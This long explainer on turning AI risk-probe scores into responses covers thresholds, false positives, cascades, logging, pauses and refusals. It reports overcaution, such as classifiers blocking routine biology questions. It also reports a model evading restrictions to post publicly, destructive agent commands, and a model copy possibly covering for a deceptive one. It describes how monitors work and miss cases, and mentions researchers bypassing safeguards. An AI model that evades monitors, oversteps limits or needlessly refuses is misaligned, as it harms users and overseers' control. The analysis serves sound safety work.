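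Training data often contains a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, therefore gives scores far too high to use as probabilities on real traffic. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of bad to benign cases in real traffic corrects this. A score of 0.88 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 on the training mixture. If only one request in 100,000 is bad, the corrected odds are about 7.4 to 100,000, a probability of 0.007 percent. With the invented costs, a score of 0.88 wouldn't even justify logging. Fallback would require a score of about 0.998, and refusal about 0.9996.

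This correction works only if the harmful and harmless prompts in training resemble those in real use, and synthetic prompts often don't. A safer method is to sort live requests into bands by score, have people label a sample from each band, and use the share of bad cases as that band's probability. This is slow when real cases are rare. A sample of 1,000 flags from the first example would include about 18 real cases, but chance could easily make that 10 or 26. Missed cases are much harder to find, since only about one in a million unflagged requests is a real case, and a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. The developer therefore has to estimate the detection rate from planted or simulated attacks, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

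The probes that Kortukov and colleagues tested typically missed the true probability by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the whole ladder above lies between 0 and 3 percent. Many of the behaviors they studied were common, and the errors could be smaller for rare ones, but it isn't safe to assume that a probe can tell 0.4 percent from 3 percent until someone has checked it on cases in that range.

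Calibration can also become outdated. If someone posts a working attack online and the number of bad requests rises from 100 to 10,000 a day, the odds that a request with any given score is bad rise about a hundredfold. A system that keeps its old thresholds will then respond too mildly.

### Many checks in one task

A chat may involve one check, while an agent working for several hours may make hundreds of calls, each with its own check. If a benign call has a probability f of setting off a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is

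1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.05 percent, this is about 5 percent for 100 calls, 22 percent for 500 and 39 percent for 1,000. To interrupt no more than 1 percent of benign tasks with 500 calls, the developer would have to lower the false positive rate per call to about 0.002 percent.

In practice, false alarms within a task are often correlated. A probe that reacts to the vocabulary of a biochemistry project will probably do so on call after call, while a tax spreadsheet may never trigger it. This clustering usually lowers the share of tasks with at least one false alarm, but it makes the affected tasks nearly impossible to finish. Checking more steps gives a system more chances to catch real misconduct, but if the misconduct happens in a single step, the checks on other steps may add only false alarms.

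The problem also exists within a single answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that scores the text at every token and stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold. The system can't take back a stop, so the highest score in the answer decides the outcome. One version of the training therefore used the highest score so far as the classifier's prediction at each token, which improved its performance. A false positive rate per token would be of little use for judging such a system. The paper instead reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic to Claude's chat service. For the invented service with 10 million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 additional refusals a day.

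### How Google set a threshold for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes for detecting cyberattacks by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. They weighted false positives on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false positives on benign security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, at 2. They wanted the probes to almost never flag ordinary requests, but accepted occasional flags on benign security questions.

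Only the first two weights affected the threshold, because the data used to set it consisted of ordinary requests and short attacks, with no benign security questions. The weight of 2 mattered when the researchers compared finished probes on other data.

Google's weights of 50 for false positives and 5 for missed attacks apply to the rates of these errors, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a percentage point of false positives affects about 100,000 times as many requests as a percentage point of missed attacks. Weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily then amounts to treating one missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as one false positive. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the ratio falls to about 100. Google hasn't published what share of requests are attacks, so we can't tell from the weights alone how it values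 the two errors.

The weights determine how much evidence a flag requires. To minimize 50 times the false-alarm rate plus 5 times the miss rate, the threshold should be set where a score is ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary requests. This is a modest standard when attacks are very rare, because a score at the threshold multiplies the already small odds of an attack by only ten.

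The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments made these errors on the test data:

| Traffic | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False positive | 0.7% |
| Ordinary requests inside very long code | False positive | 1.23% |
| Short benign security questions | False positive | 6.71% |
| Benign security conversations | False positive | 11.48% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.58% |
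| Attacks inside very long code | Missed | 3.03% |
| Conversations that escalate to an attack | Missed | 26.25% |
| Attacks disguised with known tricks | Missed | 2.41% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote to blend into a story | Missed | 42.46% |

A short benign security question was almost ten times as likely to set off the probe as an ordinary request, and a benign conversation about security was about 16 times as likely. The two security datasets are small compared with the variety of real security work, but the higher rates are unsurprising because defenders and attackers ask about the same things.

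With these error rates, the hypothetical service with 100 attacks a day would catch about 91 of them if they were short and undisguised, but it would also raise about 70,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.13 percent. Gemini's actual precision could be higher, partly because the ordinary short requests in the test were all about coding, which is closer to hacking than most of what people ask. Still, under the assumptions above, a precision anywhere near 0.13 percent would justify only logging the alarms or running a second check before withholding an answer.

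### Who bears the false positives

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows how unevenly false positives can fall. Its biology classifiers may not read activations, but thresholds work the same way for any score. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. It acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests because it had tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that false positives disrupted, not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, which may each contain one request or several hundred.

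The average hid large differences between kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw a fallback on about 8 percent of its tasks, most of them science questions. The safeguards intervened in about 35 percent of the long agent tasks that make up Agents' Last Exam. Subject matter contributed to the difference, and task length may have too, since each step is another chance for a flag, but the published figures don't separate the two.

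An anonymous test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked only 11 of the 15 in virology and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36 percent means little because the tester chose the mix of subjects. Zero blocks out of 45 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, but the difference between biology and those three subjects is far too large to be chance.

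It was also deliberate. Anthropic explained in August that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Under the cost rule, H was so high that even a tiny p exceeded the threshold, and the classifier could not yet distinguish questions about giraffes from questions about pathogens well enough to give them very different values of p.

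Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing benign uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. It reported that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. It also found that dangerous requests generally still triggered the classifier. If they did, about 85 percent of the old classifier's fallbacks came from requests that the company was now willing to let Fable 5 answer, and precision at launch was at most about 15 percent by the revised standard. However, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, applies the 85 percent more narrowly, to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the figure measures the drop in false positives and can't be used to estimate precision.

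Even after the update, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Most people who ask such questions for work are presumably legitimate researchers, but Anthropic doesn't count these fallbacks as errors, because it means to block such requests from the general public. Its cybersecurity figures have the same problem. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to allow benign work such as debugging and log analysis, but to block penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission. The false positives therefore don't include professional testers whose legitimate work is blocked.

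A published false positive rate can therefore fall because the developer has changed what it allows. Anthropic told users of Claude Code to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and it attributed this partly to letting the model look for software vulnerabilities. Users benefit either way, but only a better classifier reduces errors without permitting more. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another drop in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the old ones.

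Anthropic has also moved the threshold the other way, toward blocking more requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the company blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In June, researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

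By the cost rule, that looks like a poor trade. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so blocking Fable 5 averted little harm. The stronger argument for the new classifier is that it helped restore users' access to the model. The same margin might also stop a more dangerous variant of the technique, although nobody has published an estimate of how often it would.

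Users disagreed about whether a 5 percent fallback rate was too high. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that the realistic alternative was no Fable 5 at all, which would have left everyone with the weaker Opus 100 percent of the time. That is a good argument for releasing the model with crude safeguards, but it doesn't show that the threshold was right, because once the model is available, each unnecessary fallback gives a user the weaker model needlessly. Mowshowitz agreed, and wanted Anthropic to cut the rate to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent.

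### Costs that escape the count

The cost rule depends on an accurate estimate of c, and developers can easily set c too low. A log of false positives records that the system withheld an answer, but not what the user did next. A student may lose a minute rephrasing the question, while a company running many agents at once may lose much more. According to the anonymous test of Fable 5, a block in Claude Code appeared as an error message about an apparent violation of the usage policy, and one such error could halt a whole job involving several agents. Even if the customer then abandons the job, the log shows only one false positive.

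The size of c depends heavily on the type of response. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the score was 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but 56 percent when each block counted as a failure. This suggests that fallback hurts users far less than refusal on exam questions. The gap may be smaller on difficult tasks that Opus 4.8 can't finish.

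False positives can also cause the kind of harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. If a classifier stops a programmer from fixing a security hole, the hole stays open for attackers. A patient who can't get help with a lab result may turn to a worse source. If c includes only a few minutes of annoyance, it leaves out both harms.

Lost trust is even harder to measure, because users react to the interruptions they remember and expect as well as the current one. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one businessman's account, not a measurement. But when customers leave, the system also loses the requests it would have handled correctly, and some customers may move to a provider with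 weaker safeguards. A strict threshold could then protect fewer people than a looser one.

False positives also wear down reviewers. At a precision of 1.8 percent, a reviewer sees about 56 false alarms for each real case. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the 5,090 flags a day from the first example require about 424 hours of work, or 53 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers who learn that nearly every alert is false tend to dismiss alerts quickly, which hospitals and security teams call alert fatigue. If they miss half of the real cases, review prevents only half as much harm, so a flag must be about twice as likely to be real before it is worth reviewing. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch a few more cases may therefore catch fewer, because the extra alerts take reviewers' attention away from the real ones.

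## Logging the signal and checking further

The mildest response to a flag is to record it and send the answer unchanged. With the invented costs used above, logging was the best choice when the probability of misbehavior was between about 0.02 and 0.46 percent, and most flags in the worked example fell in that range. A developer can also run a further check and intervene only if it confirms the risk, which still leaves most users' answers unchanged.

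### What a log can prevent

A score alone is of little use to a reviewer. To judge a flag, the reviewer also needs the relevant part of the conversation, the token at which the score peaked, the threshold in force and what the system did next. For an agent, the log should include the commands it ran and their results. It should also record the versions of the model and the probe, because retraining either one shifts the scores and makes them incomparable with earlier ones.

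Few developers would want to store the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 377 kilobytes for each token, or 377 megabytes for an exchange of 1,000 tokens. Keeping the text takes far less storage, and the developer can run it through the model again to try a new probe on old cases, as long as they still have that version of the model.

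Logging a warning sign can only prevent later harmful answers, not the one that was flagged. Suppose someone needs 20 answers to carry out a fraud and asks for five a day. A reviewer who reads the flags every evening and suspends the account after the first day prevents 15 of the 20 answers. A review at the end of the week would prevent none, because the person would have all 20 by the fourth day.

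When the model itself misbehaves, there may be no account to suspend, and the people who most need the log are those who train the model. They can look for a pattern across many users, reproduce it and retrain the model. They can also compare models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the count would also fall if Astra's misbehavior were harder for the monitor to recognize, so someone has to examine unflagged tasks as well.

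Logging an action doesn't undo it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as the contest's rules ask entrants to do. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Little harm came of this leak. If the model had posted customers' data, however, a log would not have made the data private again.

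### What a log costs in privacy

In the worked example, a developer who keeps every flagged conversation stores about 5,000 harmless ones a day, or 1.8 million a year. A probe for biological or cyber misuse collects the work of scientists and security staff, and a probe for self-harm would collect some of the most private things users type. Employees will read some of these conversations, and anyone who steals them gets them already sorted by subject.

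The developer can reduce the privacy risk of keeping these records by deleting them after a fixed period, limiting who can open them, or storing less than the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or violence. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation, and a reviewer who had only the note couldn't correct it.

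Keeping no records also has drawbacks. Some business customers have "zero data retention" arrangements, which restrict what OpenAI may keep of their traffic. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, any customer can temporarily lose access to certain models once suspicious activity passes set thresholds. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also reject individual requests, probably because it can't later review what it hasn't kept. These customers get more privacy but probably also more interruptions when a classifier is wrong.

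### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on the cases that the cheap check flags or can't decide. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a linear probe scores every token from activations at all layers while Claude writes its answer. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. If the average passes a low threshold, the system sends the prompt and the answer so far to a separate language model, which Anthropic has fine-tuned to classify such exchanges. The system then combines the two outputs, using the raw totals z from before the sigmoid:

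z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe's total is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. A system that refused above zero would let this answer continue, even though the probe alone would have stopped it. The threshold for sending a case for further checking can be low, because a false alarm there uses some computing and perhaps adds a short wait, and the user may never notice.

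In the worked example, 100 of 10 million daily requests would go wrong, and the probe flags 90 of these along with about 5,000 harmless requests. Suppose a further check keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and only 2 percent of the false ones. About 86 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8 percent to about 46 percent. The service now misses 14 or 15 bad cases a day instead of 10. If people spend five minutes reviewing each remaining flag, they need 15.5 hours a day instead of 424.

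A check this good removes fallback from the ladder of responses. Suppose the system holds the answer for ten seconds while the check runs, and refuses if the check confirms the flag. A harmless user then loses about 0.37 minutes on average, from 0.17 minutes of waiting plus a 2 percent chance of a refusal that wastes 10 minutes. The response averts 95 percent of 95 percent of the harm, or about 90 percent. Fallback delayed harmless users by 3 minutes and averted only 70 percent. By the same rule as before, checking is better than logging above a probability of about 0.04 percent, and refusing without a check is better than checking only above about 17 percent. These figures leave out the computation the check requires and assume that it is equally accurate across the whole range.

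### What Anthropic and Google measured

Anthropic tried its cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording the decisions without acting on them. The probe sent on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent. Fewer than one in a hundred of the cases that the probe sent on therefore ended in a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this system with three others:

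| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe cascade uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier for the whole exchange. Most of the saving comes from running the larger model less often. Suppose running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. In the cascade without a probe, a classifier that needed about a third as much compute screened everything and sent on about 10 percent, which took roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A probe needs almost no compute, so a cascade that sends on 5.5 percent takes about 0.055 units, an eighth as much as the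 cascade without a probe. The rest of the saving comes from newer models and faster software. The updated version of the larger classifier alone needed about a third of the compute of the one it replaced.

The drop in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic contrasts the probe cascade's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But the last-generation system in the table had already reached 0.073 percent. The single classifier and the cascade of two classifiers both refused less often than the probe cascade, though the probe cascade uses much less compute than either.

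A low refusal rate also doesn't guarantee high precision. On the invented service, a rate of 0.05 percent would mean 5,000 refusals a day, and at most 100 of them could be correct. Anthropic's traffic may contain a larger share of attacks, but the paper doesn't estimate that share.

When testers tried to break the safeguards, the probe cascade had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and the single classifier had two in 226,000. There were too few failures to rank the two systems, but the results don't suggest that the cascade, which uses less compute, is weaker.

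In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe alone when its score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking whether the request was an attack. With about 8 percent of cases sent to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. With fewer cases sent, it could still match or beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers used the test data to compare different shares of cases to send to Flash, which probably makes the best result look slightly better than it should.

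Sending Flash more cases eventually made the results worse, apparently because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the cases it scored as extreme. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, did worse than Flash as the second check at every level of cost. On its own, it missed 16 percent of short attacks, compared with Flash's 9 percent. A developer has to test the checker on the task, because a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will do as a checker.

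Acting on a very high score without checking further is risky when attacks are rare. With the invented costs, it would make sense only if the probability of an attack were above about 17 percent. In the earlier example, even the 590 flags with the highest scores had an average probability of about 12 percent, so it would have been better to check those too.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

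The 46 percent precision in the worked example depends on the further check wrongly flagging only 2 percent of the harmless requests that the probe has already flagged. The developer should measure that rate on harmless requests that the probe has flagged, such as a nurse's question about poisons, because ordinary traffic consists mostly of requests about things like recipes and spreadsheets. If half of the harmless requests that fool the probe also fool the further check, 2,500 false alarms remain and precision is only about 3.3 percent. If the check repeats all of the probe's false alarms, it adds delay and expense without protecting any harmless user.

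The 10 bad requests that the probe doesn't flag never reach the further check, so even a perfect check would miss them. The developer can lower the probe's threshold to catch more of them, but then the check has to be much stricter. Suppose the looser probe catches 99 of the 100 bad requests and flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, or about 500,000. A check that wrongly confirms 2 percent of those leaves 10,000 false alarms, and precision falls to about 0.9 percent. To get back to 100 false alarms, the check could wrongly confirm only one in 5,000.

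Some evidence suggests that a probe, which uses the protected model's own activations, makes different mistakes from a text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared how different checks ranked about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. The probe and a classifier agreed less than two classifiers of different sizes did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But the comparison covered only attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms. Anthropic also trained the probe on scores from one of its classifiers, so if the rules behind those scores wrongly treat a harmless subject as dangerous, both checks will probably make that mistake.

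When the concern is the model's own misconduct, a second model used to check it can fail because the two are too similar. Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check requests addressed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is reasonable for catching misuse by users. But a copy may accept a model's false claim for the same reason the model made it, and a model inclined to deceive people might cover for its copy. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that Anthropic's and Google's cascades both address only misuse, so their results don't show how well the same design would catch a deceptive model. A checker from a different model family is safer for that purpose, and a test that doesn't rely on a model's judgment, such as rerunning the agent's code, is better still.

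### Holding the answer while a check runs

A cascade protects users from most false alarms, but a user whose request is flagged has to wait for the slower check. On a help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes this process for requests that its automated systems associate with cybersecurity or biological risk. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user sees a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." If the check clears the answer, the answer continues. Otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says that a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation of its rules.

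The notice may include an offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these additional checks. The switch is optional, and OpenAI promises that this control won't change models without telling the user. Giving people the choice makes sense because they know how urgent their work is and how good the result must be. Presumably OpenAI can exempt Luna because a weaker model adds less to what an attacker could already do.

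Waiting for a check is only useful if the system holds back the dangerous part in the meantime. A check that starts after half an answer has appeared can withhold only the other half, and the important step may have been in the first. The system can reduce this problem by displaying text a few sentences behind what the model has written, which gives the check time to work but makes every user wait slightly longer for the first words.

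OpenAI sometimes extends the checks to a whole account. After many recent biology or cybersecurity requests that its systems consider potentially risky, it may temporarily check every request the account sends to the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned for activity in Codex to affect the same person's use of ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks end after a period without further risky activity, but new activity extends that period, so OpenAI gives no fixed length. A user can report a mistaken block with the thumbs-down button, but this doesn't immediately lift the checks.

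An account's history changes the base rate, which is the statistical reason to check whole accounts. If one in 500 requests from previously flagged accounts would go wrong, rather than one in 100,000, a flag from the probe in the worked example would be right about 78 percent of the time. This assumes that the earlier flags were reasonably accurate. But a toxicologist may collect dozens of flags in a week because the same vocabulary sets off the classifier each time, and the twentieth is no better evidence of bad intent than the first.

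When a company serves many people through one account, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization's access over a few people's behavior if it can't tell the company's users apart. If the company sends a distinct identifier for each user, OpenAI can restrict only the person concerned, after human review and warnings.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

An agent can naturally pause between writing a command and running it. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call against the scope that the client has approved. Suppose a company has hired a tester to examine one of its servers. The software would let the agent scan that server but block a scan of a supplier's server. If the agent proposed changing a password on the approved server, which might lock out staff, the software would hold the command for a person to review.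 OpenAI also recommends keeping audit logs and setting limits on file and network access that apply regardless of the reviewer's decision. The agent should be unable to act when the review system is down.

This advice doesn't require a probe, since the trigger is the command itself. A risk signal could help by flagging commands that look routine but come with suspicious activations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 internally represented some of its destructive actions as transgressive while taking them. A system that detected this in time could have held the command for human review.

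Asking a person about every command doesn't work for long tasks. At 15 seconds each, 500 commands take more than two hours, and alert fatigue will probably set in well before the end. If the software asks only about the riskiest 1 percent, the person has five questions to answer and can consider each one properly. They need to see what the command would change and the agent's reason for running it, because someone who ordered the work may not understand the command on its own.

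In most cases of misconduct, the user is the right person to ask, but not when the agent is breaking someone else's rules on the user's behalf. For example, a programmer in a hurry may approve a shortcut around the employer's permission checks. In such cases, the question should go to whoever is responsible for the system at risk.

Reviewing commands one at a time can still fail, because a series of acceptable steps can produce a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI ran into this problem with the internal model that posted to GitHub. The company had trained the model to work alone for long periods, and after several incidents it paused internal access. It then built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

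To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. The monitor looks better if this miss is rated by its outcome than by what the command was meant to do. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt people less.

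OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a larger system for monitoring the company's own training, testing and internal use of models. In this system, activation classifiers run at every token and pass possible problems to a series of increasingly expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

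OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary is probably involved, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt would be harsh on customers, but it is easier to accept for a company's own experiments, especially after several automated checks.

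These deadlines suit slow misconduct. The model that posted to GitHub spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions, so an alert half an hour after its first attempts might have come in time. A command that deletes a database takes seconds, so only a check before it runs can stop it.

Investigating agents also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the models it watches. Anthropic's misuse cascade probably adds less than 1 percent, if its last-generation system used about as much computing as the original, for which Sharma and colleagues reported 23 percent. An exchange about a chemical is usually short, but an investigator may have to read hours of commands and reasoning to find out whether an agent had permission for what it did. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training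 run and every use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring whenever Astra, its most capable model at the time, uses tools.

### When a pause does damage

Waiting makes the most sense when an action has no deadline and nobody can reverse it. If an agent wants to delete old backups, publish a report or email ten thousand customers, an hour's delay rarely matters, but a mistake may be permanent. An agent on a long job can often continue with other work while it waits for an answer. If it can't, a request for permission at eleven at night may leave it idle until morning, and the user may respond by turning approvals off.

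In an emergency, even a short wait can be harmful. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product may set off a classifier for dangerous chemicals, and a security team trying to understand an attack in progress may set off one for hacking. The system could immediately release the safe and urgent part of the answer, such as the number for poison control, and hold back only the details that need a check. A service that people use in emergencies also shouldn't simply stop responding when the checker is down, though stopping is the right default for an agent with access to a company's servers.

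An agent can also do damage by stopping halfway through a task. Suppose it has taken a hospital's booking system offline to install an update and triggers an alarm before bringing the system back. If it pauses there, the hospital can't use the system to take bookings until a reviewer arrives. Developers can avoid this by checking the whole plan before the first disruptive step and preparing a way to restore the previous state. If an alarm comes partway through, the software can return the system to working order before it waits for a person.

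## Refusing, switching models or steering the response

A developer can act on a flag by having the service refuse the request, hand it to another model, or alter the answer while the model is writing it. A harmless user loses far more from a refusal than from a slightly altered answer. The response that prevents the most harm depends on whether the danger comes from the user or the model.

### Refusing before, during or instead of an answer

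The bluntest way to refuse is to block the request before the model generates anything and show the user a notice instead. A blocked request can't produce dangerous output, but the decision relies on the prompt alone, so this method also blocks requests that the model would have declined or answered safely.

A system that can stop a response partway through has more evidence to use, because it can check the answer as it is generated. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when this happens in Claude 4 and later models, the text breaks off and the response carries the stop reason "refusal". The user is left with a partial answer, which can be worse than none. For example, someone who has only the first half of the instructions for treating a burn may miss a warning against ice in the second half. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* advises treating any partial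 output as incomplete and discarding it.

The model can also write the refusal itself, which lets it explain the problem and offer safer help. Safety training produces refusals of this kind, but a risk signal can trigger them too. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a system called SafeSwitch that does this with two small probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

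p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply, and intervenes if the result is above 0.5. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.27, so SafeSwitch leaves the model to refuse on its own. If the probability of compliance were 0.8, the result would be 0.72 and SafeSwitch would intervene. This avoids much of the problem with probes that only recognize harmful requests, which would flag the request in both cases.

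The probe for harmful requests did worse once the model had started to answer, while the probe for compliance did better. SafeSwitch therefore lets the model write three tokens before deciding. At that point, the two probes' combined estimate for Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 above 0.90.

SafeSwitch intervenes at the model's last step, where a large table of weights called the head turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. It adds a second table, the "refusal head", to the first. Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on refusals that GPT-4 had written with explanations, so turning it on makes such refusals more likely. This training changed less than 6 percent of the model's parameters.

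They compared SafeSwitch with the original model, with a refusal head that was always on, and with a written instruction to be safe. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Original | Refusal head always on | Safety instruction | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 58.1% | 2.3% | 49.4% | 6.6% |
| Complied with harmful requests (TrustLLM) | 19.2% | 4.5% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
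| Answered harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5% | 36.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Win rate on ordinary open-ended questions | 32.6% | 17.2% | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68.1% | 66.9% | 67.7% | 68.1% |

Across the four models in the study, SafeSwitch reduced average compliance on SORRY-Bench from about 71 percent to about 9 percent and barely changed trivia scores. But the models also answered fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. The share they answered dropped by 9 to 23.5 percentage points, which is a lot for a system meant to avoid needless refusals. SafeSwitch wrongly flagged some questions about historical events and about games and films involving crime. It also missed some harmful requests when the user placed them among harmless ones.

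The safety figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on requests from both safety benchmarks. When they trained it only on requests from TrustLLM, Llama complied with 29.6 percent of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6 percent. The 29.6 percent figure is still about half of Llama's original rate.

### What a useful refusal tells the user

Han and colleagues distinguish "hard" refusals, which give no reason, from "soft" ones, which explain the refusal and suggest something constructive. SafeSwitch raised the share of soft refusals from 33 to 70 percent in Llama and from 33 to 80 percent in a model called Yi. The other two models already gave soft refusals about 95 percent of the time.

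The model's explanation for a refusal may not be the true reason, however. The refusal head makes the model write a plausible objection to the request, but the model gets no information about what set off the probe. After a false alarm, someone who asked about a heist film might get a lecture on robbery. It would be more honest to say that an automated check stopped the answer and may have been wrong.

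The user also needs to know what to change. Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, returns a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation with most classifier refusals. But the flagged text may not be the user's own. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. If a user asks for a summary of a security report and the report sets off the classifier, rewording the request won't help. A useful refusal would identify the report as the source and offer a way to report a mistake.

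More detail also helps attackers. A notice that highlights the exact phrase would show an attacker what to disguise, while naming the policy area reveals little. Where the risk is severe, I expect most developers to give only the policy area and the source document.

### Stopping an agent halfway

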